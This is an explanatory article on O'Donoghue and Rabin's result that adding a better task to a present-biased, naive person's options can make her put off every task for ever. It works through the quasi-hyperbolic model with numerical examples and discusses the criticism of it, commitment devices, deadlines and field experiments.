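# O'Donoghue and Rabin's paradox: how more options can cause more procrastination

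## Why a person can put off a worthwhile task for ever

O'Donoghue and Rabin's paradox is a result in the economic theory of procrastination in which a person who would finish a good task at once may finish nothing after a better task is added to her options. The result depends on her giving extra weight to the present and underestimating how much extra weight she will give it in future.

The economists Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin published the result in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2001. The working-paper version, *Choice and Procrastination* (2000), starts from older models in which a person has a single task and decides only when to do it. That simpler case already contains most of the mechanism, and it shows how someone can want to do a task, be free to do it, and never do it.

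### From Strotz to "Doing It Now or Later"

Economists usually assume that people discount the future exponentially, which means that each period of delay reduces the value of a pleasure or a pain by the same proportion. People who discount this way do not change their plans merely because time passes. If on Monday they would rather clean the gutters on Wednesday than on Thursday, they will still prefer Wednesday when it comes.

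Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked whether a person who draws up the best plan for her future consumption, and stays free to revise it, will keep to it if nothing unexpected happens. He found that in general she will not, and that only a constant discount rate guarantees that she will. This problem is now called dynamic inconsistency, which means that a person's ranking of two future options changes merely because time has passed. One symptom is what Strotz called the "mañana effect", in which people want to do an unpleasant thing at some future date but keep putting it off until tomorrow. A person who foresees this can bind herself in advance or choose only plans that she will actually carry out.

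The formula that economists now use came from a different problem. Phelps and Pollak (1968), in *On second-best national saving and game-equilibrium growth*, studied generations that care about their descendants but favour themselves. Laibson, in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997), applied the same formula to one person, with later selves in place of later generations. Laibson called it "quasi-hyperbolic" because it approximates the hyperbolic curves that psychologists had fitted to the choices of animals and then of people. The consumers in Laibson's model foresee that they will change their minds, so they value savings that they cannot quickly spend.

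George Akerlof had already made the opposite assumption, that people do not foresee their own behaviour, in *Procrastination and Obedience* (1991). The paper grew out of an embarrassing experience, which The New Yorker has retold. Akerlof had a box of clothes to post to his friend Joseph Stiglitz, and for more than eight months he decided every morning to send it the next day. Each delay caused a small loss, and these added up to a large one. Akerlof did not describe this as present bias, but Laibson pointed out that his model is a special case of the Phelps–Pollak formula in which consumers lack this foresight.

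O'Donoghue and Rabin compared the two assumptions in *Doing It Now or Later* (1999) and coined the term "present-biased preferences". Their opening example is a choice between seven hours of unpleasant work on April 1 and eight hours on April 15. Asked in February, almost everyone would choose the seven hours, but on April 1 most people are apt to put the work off. In their model, a person must do an activity exactly once before a deadline. They found that when the burden is immediate and the reward comes later, even a slight bias can severely harm people who do not foresee it, but does little harm to those who do.

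Sarver's *Naive Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting* (2024) illustrates the difference with a term paper that takes 3 units of effort if the student writes it on the first day, and 5, 8 or 13 on the next three days. The reward is the same whenever she writes it, and she counts everything after today at half weight. A student who trusts her future self compares 3 now with half of 5, then 5 with half of 8, then 8 with half of 13. She waits each time and ends up spending 13. A student who knows herself writes the paper on the second day, because she can see that she would put it off on the third, which leaves her a choice between 5 now and half of 13.

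### The weights and the beliefs

Write *u* for how well off a person is in a given period. In period *t* she ranks her possible futures by

U = u(t) + β [ δ u(t+1) + δ² u(t+2) + δ³ u(t+3) + … ].

The discount factor δ represents ordinary impatience and applies equally between any two neighbouring periods. The factor β multiplies all future payoffs, and a value below 1 represents present bias. If β = 1, the formula reduces to exponential discounting.

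*Present Bias* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2015) uses a calculation to show why a low δ is not enough to explain noticeable impatience over a day. If somebody discounted exponentially and cared 1 per cent more about today than about tomorrow, the difference would compound over 365 days to a factor of 0.026. The person would then care about 40 times more about now than about the same date next year, which nobody does. Noticeable impatience over a day must therefore come from something that sets the present apart, and β is the simplest way to write that down.

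A third number, β̂, is the value of β that the person expects to have in all future periods. A sophisticated person has β̂ = β and predicts her own conduct correctly. A naive person has β̂ = 1. She knows that she favours the present today but believes that she will stop doing so tomorrow. A partially naive person, with β̂ between β and 1, expects to be biased, but less than she will be. O'Donoghue and Rabin's paper introduced the formal treatment of this middle case, with the strong simplification that the person is certain of her β̂ and does not revise it.

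### One task, put off every day

In the model, a task is a pair (c, v). A person who completes it incurs the cost c immediately and receives the benefit v in every later period. She can do the task only once and need not do it at all. Suppose c = 40 and v = 20, with β = 0.6 and δ = 0.9.

The benefits, discounted by δ alone, are worth 0.9 × 20 / (1 − 0.9) = 180 at the moment of acting. If she acts today, β reduces the benefits but not the cost, so the task is worth 0.6 × 180 − 40 = 68 to her. Never acting is worth zero, so the task is worthwhile even after accounting for her present bias, and she would rather do it now than never. If she acts tomorrow, both the cost and the benefits lie in the future, so β reduces both, and the task is worth 0.6 × 0.9 × (180 − 40) = 75.6 to her today.

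| Periods of waiting | Value with β = 0.6 | Value with β = 0.8 | Long-run value (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68 | 104 | 140 |
| 1 | 75.6 | 100.8 | 126 |
| 2 | 68.04 | 90.72 | 113.4 |
| 3 | 61.24 | 81.65 | 102.06 |
| Never | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Waiting one period seems better to her by 7.6, the gap between 68 and 75.6. It turns a cost of 40 today into one that feels like 0.54 × 40 = 21.6, a saving of 18.4. She also gives up one period's benefit, which feels like 0.54 × 20 = 10.8. She waits because the saving is larger than the lost benefit.

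If she is naive, she is also sure that the wait will be short, because she expects to judge tomorrow by the last column, where acting at once (140) beats waiting (126). But tomorrow β is still 0.6, so she again values acting at once at 68 and waiting at 75.6. She postpones again, just as confidently, and never does the task. Her preferences are dynamically inconsistent, since today she ranks acting tomorrow (75.6) above acting the day after (68.04), but a day later she ranks the same two dates the other way round.

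For a naive person with one task the condition for this is short. Waiting wins when the cost saved, c(1 − βδ), exceeds the benefit lost, βδv, which is to say when

v/c < (1 − βδ)/(βδ).

Here the right-hand side is 0.46/0.54, about 0.85, and v/c is 0.5. With a cost of 40, a naive person will wait for ever to do a task whose benefit is between roughly 7.4 and 34 per period, even though doing it now is better than never doing it. The condition compares the cost with only one period's benefit and leaves out the lifetime total of 180, which later allows a better task to do harm.

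The harm from waiting builds up as Akerlof described. Measured in long-run value, which leaves out present bias, the first day's delay loses 140 − 126 = 14 and the second loses 12.6. The losses continue until the whole 140 is gone. O'Donoghue and Rabin calculate that the loss from giving in to present bias just once is at most (1 − β)/β times the cost of the task, or about 27 for this person.

After breaking many resolutions to do the task, even an optimist might begin to doubt the next one. O'Donoghue and Rabin concede that literally endless delay arises only because the model has no deadlines or learning, and that a person who saw the futility of her plans might simply do the task. But they suspect that such learning is slow in practice and does not carry over well from one situation to another. This is a conjecture that they do not derive from the model, though the argument needs only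 that learning be slow enough for the daily losses to add up.

### Why a sophisticated person acts by the third period

If the same woman has correct beliefs, she still likes a short delay, but she no longer expects to be more disciplined tomorrow, so she has to consider how long the delay would really last. The table shows that she prefers waiting one period to acting now, and barely prefers waiting two (68.04 against 68), but does not prefer waiting three. Her tolerance for delay, the longest wait that she prefers to acting now, is two periods. If the benefit were 20.1 instead of 20, her tolerance would fall to one.

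She cannot put the task off for ever, because she would foresee doing so. If she expected never to act, she would compare the 68 she gains by acting today with zero, and act today. She would also act today if she expected to wait three periods. The only plans she would stick to are those in which she would act every third period, starting in the first, second or third. Under any of these plans, she does the task by the third period.

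The argument requires that her belief about what she will do on a given date stay the same as the date approaches. Sarver shows that without this condition, even a fully sophisticated person can delay for ever. In Sarver's example, a person tolerates a delay of one period but not of two. On even days she believes that she will act on odd days, and on odd days she believes that she will act on even days. Each belief is coherent by itself, but together they let her put the task off endlessly. O'Donoghue and Rabin rule out such shifting beliefs, so that any endless delay in their model comes only from misjudged self-control.

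### How much naivety it takes

Now suppose she is partially naive, with β = 0.6 as before and β̂ = 0.8. She expects tomorrow's self to judge by the middle column of the table, where acting at once is worth 104 and waiting a period is worth 100.8, so she concludes that she will act tomorrow. A one-period delay is well within what she tolerates today, so she waits. She reasons the same way every day and never does the task, even though she foresees half of her bias.

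A person procrastinates whenever she expects her future tolerance for delay to be at least one period shorter than her current tolerance. With β̂ = 0.8, she expects a tolerance of zero periods, but her actual tolerance is two. A sophisticated person expects exactly the tolerance she has, so she never meets this condition.

O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that for any β̂ above β, however small the error, there is some situation in which a person never does a worthwhile task. But in any given situation with a worthwhile task, leaving aside knife-edge cases, she does it if her β̂ is close enough to β. The two results are compatible because how close β̂ must be depends on the situation.

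Changing the benefit in the example shows how both can be true. With a benefit of 24 instead of 20, she will now tolerate a delay of one period, and she expects to tolerate the same in future if her β̂ is below about 0.69. A person who believes her β is 0.65 therefore acts by the second period, while one who believes it is 0.75 never acts. With the original benefit of 20, the cut-off falls to about 0.6006. A person who believes her β is 0.61 when it is really 0.60 expects to wait at most two periods, finds that just tolerable, and waits for ever. In Sarver's mathematical terms, as naivety vanishes, behaviour converges to the sophisticated pattern for each decision problem taken separately, but not for all problems at once.

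The case of 0.61 may not be typical, since it depends on 68.04 just exceeding 68. The theorem shows that for any level of self-knowledge short of complete, there is some situation in which a person would put off a worthwhile task for ever. It does not establish how often real tasks fall so close to the threshold.

### Asheim's criticism

The economist Geir Asheim thinks the problem is how the model represents partial naivety. In *Procrastination, partial naivete, and behavioral welfare analysis*, Asheim (2008) also finds the cyclical plans unconvincing. In these plans, a sophisticated person does the task today because she believes she would otherwise put it off for some exact number of periods. Asheim prefers to assume that she acts with the same probability in every period until the task is done.

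Asheim's example has a cost of 1, a single benefit of 5 one period later, β = 1/2 and δ = 4/5. Acting now is worth 1, and acting next period looks worth 1.2. A sophisticated person acts with probability 1/2 each period, because at that probability waiting is also worth exactly 1 and she is indifferent. If she instead believes that her future β (written β̂) will be 3/5, she expects her later selves to act with probability 7/8, which makes waiting worth about 1.17. She then strictly prefers to wait in every period. The same is true for any β̂ above 1/2, so even slight naivety lowers her probability of acting each period from 1/2 to 0. He regards this jump as a defect.

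O'Donoghue and Rabin acknowledge in a footnote that once randomised plans are allowed, any β̂ above β can produce endless delay, provided that the person expects to tolerate some delay in future. A person can plan to randomise only if she expects her future self, with bias β̂, to be exactly indifferent between acting and waiting. Her present self has a stronger bias, so it must prefer to wait. O'Donoghue and Rabin exclude randomised plans because such plans make the analysis trivial, seem unrealistic, and disappear when the horizon is long but finite. If there is a last period, the person can reason backwards from it, which generally leaves only one plan, with no randomising.

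Asheim's alternative gives the naive person a different mistaken belief. She thinks there is some probability p that her present preferences will last into the next period, in which case she would carry out today's plan. In his example, a person with p = 0 acts with probability 1/2 each period. Solving his equation for p = 1/4 gives a probability of 1/3, and when p is 1/2 or more she always postpones. In this version, she becomes gradually less likely to act as her naivety increases, until she reaches the same endless delay.

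The dispute is about people who make small errors in predicting their own behaviour. In Asheim's account, a slightly naive person is slightly slower than a sophisticated one. In O'Donoghue and Rabin's, she behaves exactly like a sophisticated person in most situations but fails completely in a few. Both sides accept that a sufficiently naive person can put off a worthwhile task for ever.

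## How an added option can stop a person from acting

A person usually has to decide which task to do, or how much effort to put into it, as well as when to do it. An author revising a paper can answer the editor's comments briefly or thoroughly, and someone with savings can follow a friend's advice or study the investments first. In O'Donoghue and Rabin's model, the person therefore faces the same menu of tasks in every period. She can complete at most one of them, and she cannot commit herself in advance.

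### Two tasks, neither of them done

Suppose the woman from the earlier example, with β = 0.6 and δ = 0.9, is fully naive (β̂ = 1). Task A costs nothing and yields 11 in every later period. Task B, which she put off forever when it was her only task, costs 40 and yields 20 in every later period.

| Task | Worth to her if done today | Worth to her today if done tomorrow | Long-run value |
|---|---|---|---|
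| A (0, 11) | 59.4 | 53.46 | 99 |
| B (40, 20) | 68 | 75.6 | 140 |

With only A on the menu, she does it today. Waiting would save her no cost and would lose a period's benefit.

When B is added, doing B today is worth more to her than doing A today, but doing B tomorrow is worth more than either. Because she is naive, she is sure she will do B tomorrow, so she leaves both tasks for today. She reasons the same way every day and never does either task, even though A takes no effort.

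She never falls back on A because she always thinks she will do B tomorrow, which is worth 75.6 to her. A is worth 59.4, so she would do it at once if she thought the alternative was nothing.

She chooses which task to plan by its total value, counting its cost and all future benefits, but whether she starts it today depends mainly on how its cost compares with the benefit of a single period. She can therefore plan a task with a high total value and keep delaying it. Suppose a task has a cost of 40 and a benefit of about 18.4 per period. Doing it today is worth 59.4 to her, exactly as much as A. Doing it tomorrow is worth about 67.9, so she would put it off for ever, whereas she does A immediately.

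B causes this harm over a wide range of benefits. If its cost stays at 40 and its benefit is below about 16.7, she ignores B and does A at once. If the benefit is above about 34.1, she does B at once. Between these figures, B stops her from doing anything. Near the bottom of that range, A is still the best thing she could do today, and she passes it up only because B tomorrow looks better.

### How much she loses

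She ends up with a long-run value of 0, compared with 99 if A had been her only option and 140 if she had done B at once. O'Donoghue and Rabin define the welfare loss as the gap between the best possible long-run value and the actual one, divided by the cost of the best task so that the choice of units does not matter. They call a loss small if it is no larger than the most a single lapse can cause, which here is (1 − β)/β = 0.67. Her loss is 140/40 = 3.5, more than five times that limit.

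One could object to this yardstick because her preferences change from day to day, and long-run value relies on her more patient judgement. O'Donoghue and Rabin acknowledge that economists have no agreed criterion. An older, more cautious test ranks one course of action above another only if the person prefers it at some date and never prefers the other. Both tests give the same ranking in this example, because on the first day she would rather do B than never do anything (68 against 0), and on every later day she would rather have already incurred the cost and be receiving the benefits.

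O'Donoghue and Rabin reject the cautious test as a general standard because it misses some clear mistakes. Suppose that one task takes no effort and yields 1 per period, while another takes enormous effort and yields 1.01. Doing the second is plainly a mistake unless the person is almost perfectly patient. But once she has done it, her later selves enjoy the extra 0.01 per period, so the cautious test cannot rank the first task above the second.

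### Why some added task always does this

O'Donoghue and Rabin give the general result in Proposition 5. For any menu from which a person would eventually do something, there is some task that would make her procrastinate if it were added and she were at all naive, but no added option can make her procrastinate if she is sophisticated.

Adding options does not stop a sophisticated person from acting if a worthwhile task is already available, because she always ends up acting when some task is worthwhile. In the example, a sophisticated woman with only A does it at once. If B is added, she does B by the third period. Even if she waits that long, her long-run value is 113.4, compared with 99 from A, so she benefits from the same option that harms the naive woman.

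For the naive half, let (c\*, v\*) be the task that she would do from the original menu. Add a costlier task (c′, v′) that meets two conditions. The first makes the new task more attractive today than the old one:

(v′ − v\*)/(c′ − c\*) > (1 − δ)/(βδ).

The left side is the extra benefit per unit of extra cost. The second condition makes her put the new task off:

v′/c′ < (1 − βδ/β̂)/(βδ).

For a fully naive person, this is the same condition as in the single-task case. For a partially naive person, it has to allow for the delay that she expects of her future self. Write V for the discounted benefits, δv′/(1 − δ), and suppose that she expects her future self to tolerate a delay of at most d periods. That self must like waiting d periods at least as much as acting, so

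δᵈ(V − c′) ≥ V − c′/β̂.

If she waits today, the longest delay she thinks possible is d + 1 periods. Multiplying both sides by δ shows that a wait of this length is worth at least δ(V − c′/β̂), leaving out the factor β that applies to everything in the future. On the same scale, acting today is worth V − c′/β. The second condition is equivalent to δ(V − c′/β̂) > V − c′/β, so she prefers even the longest delay she expects to acting now, and she has the same preference every day. If the menu also includes another task that she expects to like better in the future, waiting looks even more attractive.

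A task can meet both conditions when β̂ is above β, because the limit in the second condition is then higher than the limit in the first. If the benefit rises by a fixed amount between these limits for each unit of extra cost, the first condition holds. As the cost grows, the original benefit v\* matters less to the ratio v′/c′, which approaches that fixed amount, so a large enough cost satisfies the second condition too. For a sophisticated person the two limits are equal, so no number lies between them.

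A and B pass both tests. Going from A to B adds 9 to the benefit and 40 to the cost, a ratio of 0.225, which is above the first limit of about 0.185. B's ratio of benefit to cost is 0.5, which is below the second limit of about 0.85.

If the woman's β̂ were 0.61, the second limit would fall to about 0.21. B would no longer satisfy it, but would still stop her by the narrow margin described earlier (the conditions are sufficient, not necessary). A task with a cost of 1,000 and a benefit of 211 would satisfy both conditions. She would expect to wait at most 12 periods to do it, would find that wait just tolerable, and would never do it. Some added task can therefore always stop a slightly naive person from acting, but the task used in the proof may have to be far larger than any on her original menu.

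### What her inaction reveals about her preferences

Economists usually infer what people prefer from what they choose. This works only if people's choices from different menus are consistent. One basic requirement, called the independence of irrelevant alternatives, is that a person who picks something from a large menu should also pick it from any smaller menu that contains it. Freeman (2016), in *Revealing Sophistication and Naïveté from Procrastination*, shows that people with time-consistent preferences satisfy this requirement when they choose how and when to complete a task.

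The naive woman violates it. Doing nothing is possible on both menus. She ends up doing nothing when she has A and B, so she should also end up doing nothing when she has only A, but then she does A.

Her intentions are consistent. When only A is available, she intends to do A, and when both are available, she intends to do B, which she ranks higher. The violation appears only because she doesn't carry out the second plan. An observer who concluded from her inaction that she cares about neither task would be wrong about both. O'Donoghue and Rabin jokingly propose a "Strong Axiom of Revealed Procrastination", according to which we learn even less from seeing someone never do a task when she has several to choose from than when she has only one.

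Freeman is more hopeful, because an observer can learn a good deal from seeing the same person choose from two suitable menus. The main result of the published version, *Revealing Naïveté and Sophistication from Procrastination and Preproperation* (2021), is that adding an opportunity the person does not use can cause only a naive person to act later and only a sophisticated person to act earlier.

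The following numbers fit an example in Freeman's draft and illustrate how an added option can delay action. Let β = 1/2 and δ = 1, and suppose that a person must take exactly one of several dated rewards. If she can have 4 today or 6 tomorrow, she takes the 4, since tomorrow's 6 counts as only 3. Now add a reward of 10 on the third day. If she is naive, she waits for the 10, because half of 10 is more than 4. But the next day she takes the 6, because it is more than half of 10, so the added reward delays her by a day even though she never takes it.

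A sophisticated person offered only the 4 and the 10 would wait for the 10 and get it. If she can also take the 6 on the second day, she realises she would give in to it, so she takes the 4 today. Here the extra option hurts her and helps the naive person, who gets 6 instead of 4. Proposition 5 therefore rules out endless delay for sophisticated people, but it doesn't show that more choice is always safe for them. O'Donoghue and Rabin add that in their model extra options cannot harm a sophisticated person severely. Options that exist only on particular days can still harm her by making her act too soon.

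Extra options can do harm even when the future is finite and the person does act. In *Time-Inconsistent Planning*, Kleinberg and Oren (2014) study a naive agent who must reach a goal through a network of steps, each with its own cost. In one network, the steps on the first route cost 16, 2 and 2. The steps on the second cost 8, 8 and 8. A third route shares its first step with the second, and its steps cost 8, 2 and 16. An agent who counts future costs at half weight starts on the second route, because it seems to cost 16 and the first seems to cost 18. After one step, the third route seems to cost less than the second (10 against 12), so the agent switches to it, for a total cost of 26. If only the first route had existed, the total would have been 20. A time-consistent agent would have taken the first route from the start, and removing options could never have helped that agent.

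### When higher stakes make delay worse

O'Donoghue and Rabin's second main result is that a person may procrastinate more over important goals than unimportant ones. Their example uses the same two tasks and the same naive woman, but lowers δ to 0.8. It then doubles the benefits of both tasks, and doubles them again, while keeping the costs at 0 and 40.

| Benefits of A and B | A today | B today | Her plan for tomorrow, valued today | What she does |
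|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 and 20 | 26.4 | 8 | A, 21.12 | A at once |
| 22 and 40 | 52.8 | 56 | B, 57.6 | Nothing, ever |
| 44 and 80 | 105.6 | 152 | B, 134.4 | B at once |

With the lowest benefits, she does A, the task with no cost, at once. Doubling the benefits makes B worth its cost, so she plans to do B instead, but one period's benefit is still too small to make her start. After the second doubling, she would lose enough by waiting one period that she starts. Raising δ from 0.8 to 0.9 with the original benefits has the same effect as the first doubling. She becomes more patient and goes from doing A at once to doing nothing, as in the first table.

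This requires present bias, naivety and more than one option. If B were her only task, she would put it off at the first two levels and do it at the third, so higher stakes could only help. With several tasks, higher stakes still make her less likely to put off any particular one, but they can also lead her to plan on a task that takes more effort. Either effect can be larger.

If the menu has a most productive task, one that yields the largest possible benefit at the lowest cost for that benefit, her plans can become only so ambitious. Once she plans to do that task, raising the benefits further only makes her more likely to act. Proposition 8 covers menus without such a task. Suppose that extra effort always brings some extra benefit, but the benefit per unit of cost shrinks towards zero as the effort grows. Then anyone who is even slightly naive will do nothing if she is patient enough.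 As δ approaches 1, a small improvement that lasts forever becomes worth almost any effort, so she plans ever more elaborate tasks, while one day's benefit becomes tiny compared with the cost of starting.

In a simple case, the benefit of each option on the menu is the square root of the effort it takes, so four times the effort doubles the benefit. The formulas then imply that a fully naive person never acts if δ is greater than β. With β = 0.6, she acts if δ is 0.5 and never does if δ is 0.9. Multiplying all the benefits by a constant doesn't change whether she acts, because her planned effort grows with them. On other menus, O'Donoghue and Rabin find that multiplying the benefits by a large enough constant can cause procrastination or end it.

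Adding the same amount to every task's benefit is more reliable. It increases what she loses by delaying without making the harder tasks more attractive relative to the easier ones, so a large enough addition always gets her to act. In the first example, with δ = 0.9, an extra 14.1 per period on both A and B would make her do B at once.

### The retirement account

O'Donoghue and Rabin apply both results to a person who has $10,000 to save for retirement in 30 years. Her money is in a checking account that pays 1 per cent, and she knows of an account that pays 6 per cent and is easy to open. With some searching, she could find one that pays 6.2 per cent. After 30 years, her $10,000 would grow to about $13,500 at 1 per cent, $57,400 at 6 per cent and $60,800 at 6.2 per cent.

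The search is worth planning because it would add about $3,300 by the time she retires. It is also easy to put off, because leaving the money where it is for another day costs her only about $1.40 in interest at first, even compared with the 6.2 per cent account. That is a small loss compared with spending an afternoon comparing accounts. If she had only $1,000 to invest, the better rate would add about $330, and she might simply open the 6 per cent account.

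She could avoid most of the loss by moving the money to the 6 per cent account now and searching for a better one later. She can't do this in the basic model, where she can complete only one task, but O'Donoghue and Rabin accept that she may well make the first move at once if a second transfer is free. If she means to move the money only once, to the best account, she can spend years intending to earn the extra 0.2 percentage points while the money stays at 1 per cent. If she never moves it, she retires with about $44,000 less than she would have had in the 6 per cent account.

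## Commitment, deadlines and other ways to end the delay

If people fail to act because they change their minds, one remedy is to bind their later choices. Economists call an arrangement that does this a commitment device. Examples include a deadline with a penalty and the removal of an option. In O'Donoghue and Rabin's model, such a device can get a naive person to act, but she sees no reason to want one.

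### What commitment is worth to each person

If the woman with tasks A and B on her menu is naive, she expects to do B tomorrow, which is worth 75.6 to her today. With A alone, she would do A at once, which is worth 59.4. She would therefore give up as much as 16.2 to keep B on the menu, even though having it leads her to procrastinate. She would pay nothing for a contract that forced her to do B tomorrow, because she expects to do it anyway.

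A sophisticated woman may pay for that contract, and how much she would pay depends on when she would otherwise act. The model allows her three plans. The table shows what each woman would pay and how each change would affect her long-run value, before subtracting any payment.

| Without the change, she | Would pay for a contract to do B tomorrow | Effect of the contract on long-run value | Would pay to keep B on the menu | Effect of losing B on long-run value |
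|---|---|---|---|---|
| never acts (naive) | 0 | +126 | 16.2 | +99 |
| does B today (sophisticated) | 7.6 | −14 | 8.6 | −41 |
| does B tomorrow (sophisticated) | 0 | 0 | 16.2 | −27 |
| does B in two periods (sophisticated) | 7.56 | +12.6 | 8.64 | −14.4 |

The naive woman would gain by far the most from the contract but offers nothing for it. A sophisticated woman who would otherwise act today offers the most. She wants the contract because it lets her put B off for exactly one day, though the contract makes her worse off by her own long-run standard. Willingness to pay for commitment is therefore a poor guide to who needs it.

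A slightly naive woman might buy the contract for a small benefit and get a much larger one. If she believes her β is 0.61 when it is really 0.60, she may expect to do B two periods from now. She would then pay up to 7.56 to do it a day sooner, without knowing that she would otherwise never do it.

### Deadlines

Suppose both tasks are no longer available after a certain date. Every day before the last, the naive woman still prefers acting tomorrow to acting today, so she waits. On the last day her only alternative to acting is never acting, so she compares 68 with zero and does B.

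How much a deadline helps her depends on how close it is. If the last day is three periods away, her long-run value is about 102, slightly more than the 99 she would have got from A alone. If it is four periods away, her long-run value is about 92, so she would have done better without B.

A sophisticated person facing a deadline reasons backwards from it. She would act on the last day, and because she tolerates a wait of at most two days, she would also act on the fourth-to-last day, the seventh-to-last and so on. With ten days available, she acts on the first day, and with eleven, she waits until the second.

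In this model a task is equally burdensome every day, so nobody gains by waiting for a free afternoon. In practice the burden varies, and a deadline can force someone to act at a bad time or miss the chance altogether. Bisin and Hyndman (2020), in *Present-bias, procrastination and deadlines in a field experiment*, tested whether deadlines help under these conditions. They paid students to alphabetize lists of 150 or 200 words on a website, in their own time. If a list contained a mistake, the website reported it but didn't show where it was.

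Some students had a week to complete one list for $20, and others had two weeks to complete up to three lists for $15 each. Under each arrangement, one group had only the final deadline, and another could choose earlier deadlines. A third group with three lists had to meet evenly spaced deadlines. Students who missed a deadline lost the payment for that list.

Many students wanted to bind themselves. With one list, 31.4 per cent chose an earlier deadline, although many of these deadlines were less than 12 hours before the end. With three lists, between 33 and 62 per cent, depending on the session, chose an earlier deadline for the first list.

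The deadlines did not clearly help. With one list, 57.1 per cent of the students who could choose a deadline finished, against 45.6 per cent of those who could not, but a gap of this size could easily be due to chance. With three lists, students completed 47.0 per cent of the lists when they had only the final deadline, 40.6 per cent with imposed deadlines and 36.8 per cent when they could choose. The difference between 47.0 and 36.8 per cent is statistically significant. Many students started close to a deadline, made a mistake and ran out of time, and those who gave up on one list rarely attempted the next.

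Bisin and Hyndman conclude that the students set deadlines badly, partly because they overestimated their ability to finish and to persevere after a failed attempt. They also argue that students with several lists underestimated their own self-control, the opposite of the mistake in O'Donoghue and Rabin's model. But they identify present-biased students from survey answers that were associated with setting a deadline. A fully naive student has no reason to set one, so the experiment provides little evidence about the people the paradox concerns.

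In an earlier experiment, Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch found that deadlines improved students' work. Bisin and Hyndman reanalysed the data and found that, in the first of the experiment's two studies, the gain was statistically significant for final grades but not for the assignments that had the deadlines.

### Removing or adding options for someone else

A friend could help the naive woman by removing B, but would have to be right that she is naive, because a sophisticated woman would be worse off without it.

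Kleinberg and Oren's network model can be used to work out which options to remove. In the version used here, the person receives a reward at the end and quits if the remaining work seems to require more effort than the reward is worth.

In one example, a student must complete two projects during a three-week course. Her effort in a week is 1 if she does no project, 4 if she does one and 9 if she does both. On the same scale, she gets a reward of 16 for finishing the course. She is naive and gives half weight to everything after the current week, including the reward.

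At the start, the plan that seems to take the least effort is to do nothing this week and one project in each of the next two, with a perceived effort of 1 + (4 + 4)/2 = 5. In the second week, doing one project now and one later seems to take 4 + 4/2 = 6, while leaving both until the end seems to take 1 + 9/2 = 5.5, so she leaves both. In the last week, the two projects take 9 and the reward feels like 8, so she drops out.

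The instructor can prevent this by requiring one project by the end of the second week. In the network, where each point is a stage of progress, the deadline removes the point at which two weeks have passed and no project is complete. The student then does one project in the second week, because 6 is less than 8, and the other in the third.

Removing options is not always enough. *Structural Approach to Guiding a Present-Biased Agent* (Belova, Dementiev and colleagues, 2026) studies a helper who can also add steps and who wants the agent to complete particular tasks along the way. In its example, Alice wants Bob, an engineer, to do an evaluation before he finishes a project. Bob gives the future half weight, so his reward of 36 feels like 18.

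The route that includes the evaluation has three steps costing 10 each. At the outset it seems to Bob to cost 20, so he would never choose it. He prefers a shortcut that begins with the same step. If Alice blocks the shortcut, he takes another route that leaves out the evaluation. Its steps cost 10, 8 and 8, but it seems to him to cost 18. If she blocks that route too, he quits.

Alice instead blocks the shortcut and adds a link of cost 1 from the end of the other route's first step to the start of the evaluation. Bob starts out planning to take the steps that cost 10, 8 and 8. After the first, the two remaining steps seem to cost 12, but the new link, the evaluation and the final step together seem to cost only 11. He switches and finishes at a total cost of 31. Alice needs the route he abandons because he would never start without it. So an option that a naive person never completes can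 help her finish a task, as well as prevent her from finishing it.

Alice also has to know Bob's β and the cost of every step. Even if she does, finding the smallest set of changes is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method fast enough for every large case. Belova and colleagues prove that the problem stays NP-hard even for some networks that are almost as simple as trees. They also give a method that is efficient when the network is close to a tree and its routes have few different total costs.

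### Required and chosen payment schedules

In *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing*, DiTraglia, McIntosh and colleagues (2026) report an experiment in Mexico City that compared requiring structured payments with letting borrowers choose them. It involved about 4,500 borrowers who had left valuables, usually gold, as security for a loan. Under the standard contract, a borrower can pay whenever she likes, but if she defaults she loses the valuables and everything she has repaid. Borrowers estimated their chance of recovering their valuables at 92 per cent on average, but 44 per cent of loans ended in default.

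The researchers randomly gave some borrowers the standard contract and others a contract with three monthly payments and a 2 per cent fee on any late instalment. A third group could choose between the two, and only 11 per cent chose the monthly payments. In the 14 earlier studies of commitment with penalties that DiTraglia and colleagues cite, take-up ranged from 11 to 73 per cent and averaged 22 per cent.

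Requiring monthly payments reduced borrowers' average financial cost by 19 per cent, or 183 pesos, and reduced defaults by 17.5 per cent. One group of borrowers had to accept the schedule, while another could choose whether to. The two groups' contracts differed only for people who would turn the schedule down, so the researchers compared the groups to estimate that the schedule would save such people 192 pesos on average. The estimate for those who chose the schedule was 112 pesos, but this figure is very uncertain because so few did.

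Naive present bias predicts low demand for a schedule that would help most of the people who refuse it. But when DiTraglia and colleagues measured present bias, it predicted neither who chose the schedule nor who benefited. Among borrowers who turned it down, the schedule would have saved those with present bias an estimated 87 pesos and the others 202, a difference that could be due to chance.

Borrowers' confidence was somewhat more closely related to the benefits. Among those who declined the schedule, the saving was 216 pesos for borrowers who had said they were certain to recover their property and 46 pesos for the rest, though this difference is also not statistically significant. Of the borrowers with standard contracts who were certain, 42 per cent defaulted. Certainty did not predict who chose the schedule either.

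These results do not rule out present bias. The researchers measured it crudely, with hypothetical choices between sums of money, and naivety about present bias can make a borrower overconfident. The experiment gives good evidence that people turn down structure that would save them money, but much weaker evidence about why. It also does not show that structure makes borrowers better off overall, since some may value the freedom to pay late more than the pesos they would save.

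### Learning from broken plans

A person who soon learned from her broken plans would not need help to stop procrastinating. O'Donoghue and Rabin doubt that people learn so quickly. They add that someone may accept that she has a general problem with self-control and still underestimate it each time a new task comes along. If the naive woman learned slowly and needed ten broken plans before she did B, she would already have lost 91 of B's long-run value of 140.

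Christensen and Murooka (2019), in *Procrastination and Learning about Self-Control*, argue that people may put off learning how much self-control they have. The person in their model is unsure how patient she will be in future. She can choose to find out, but doing so takes up a period in which she cannot do anything else.

In one example, she must learn about herself before she can do a task that costs 1 and brings slightly more than 1.5 a day later. She discounts hyperbolically, with weights of 1, 2/3, 1/2 and 2/5 for today and the next three days. Today, she values doing the task tomorrow at about 0.08 and doing it the day after at about 0.10. If she learns today, she will probably do the task tomorrow, so she would rather learn tomorrow and leave the task until the day after. If she is more than about 86 per cent sure that she will be patient in future, she puts off the learning even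 though it costs her nothing. With no deadline and enough confidence, she never learns and never does the task.

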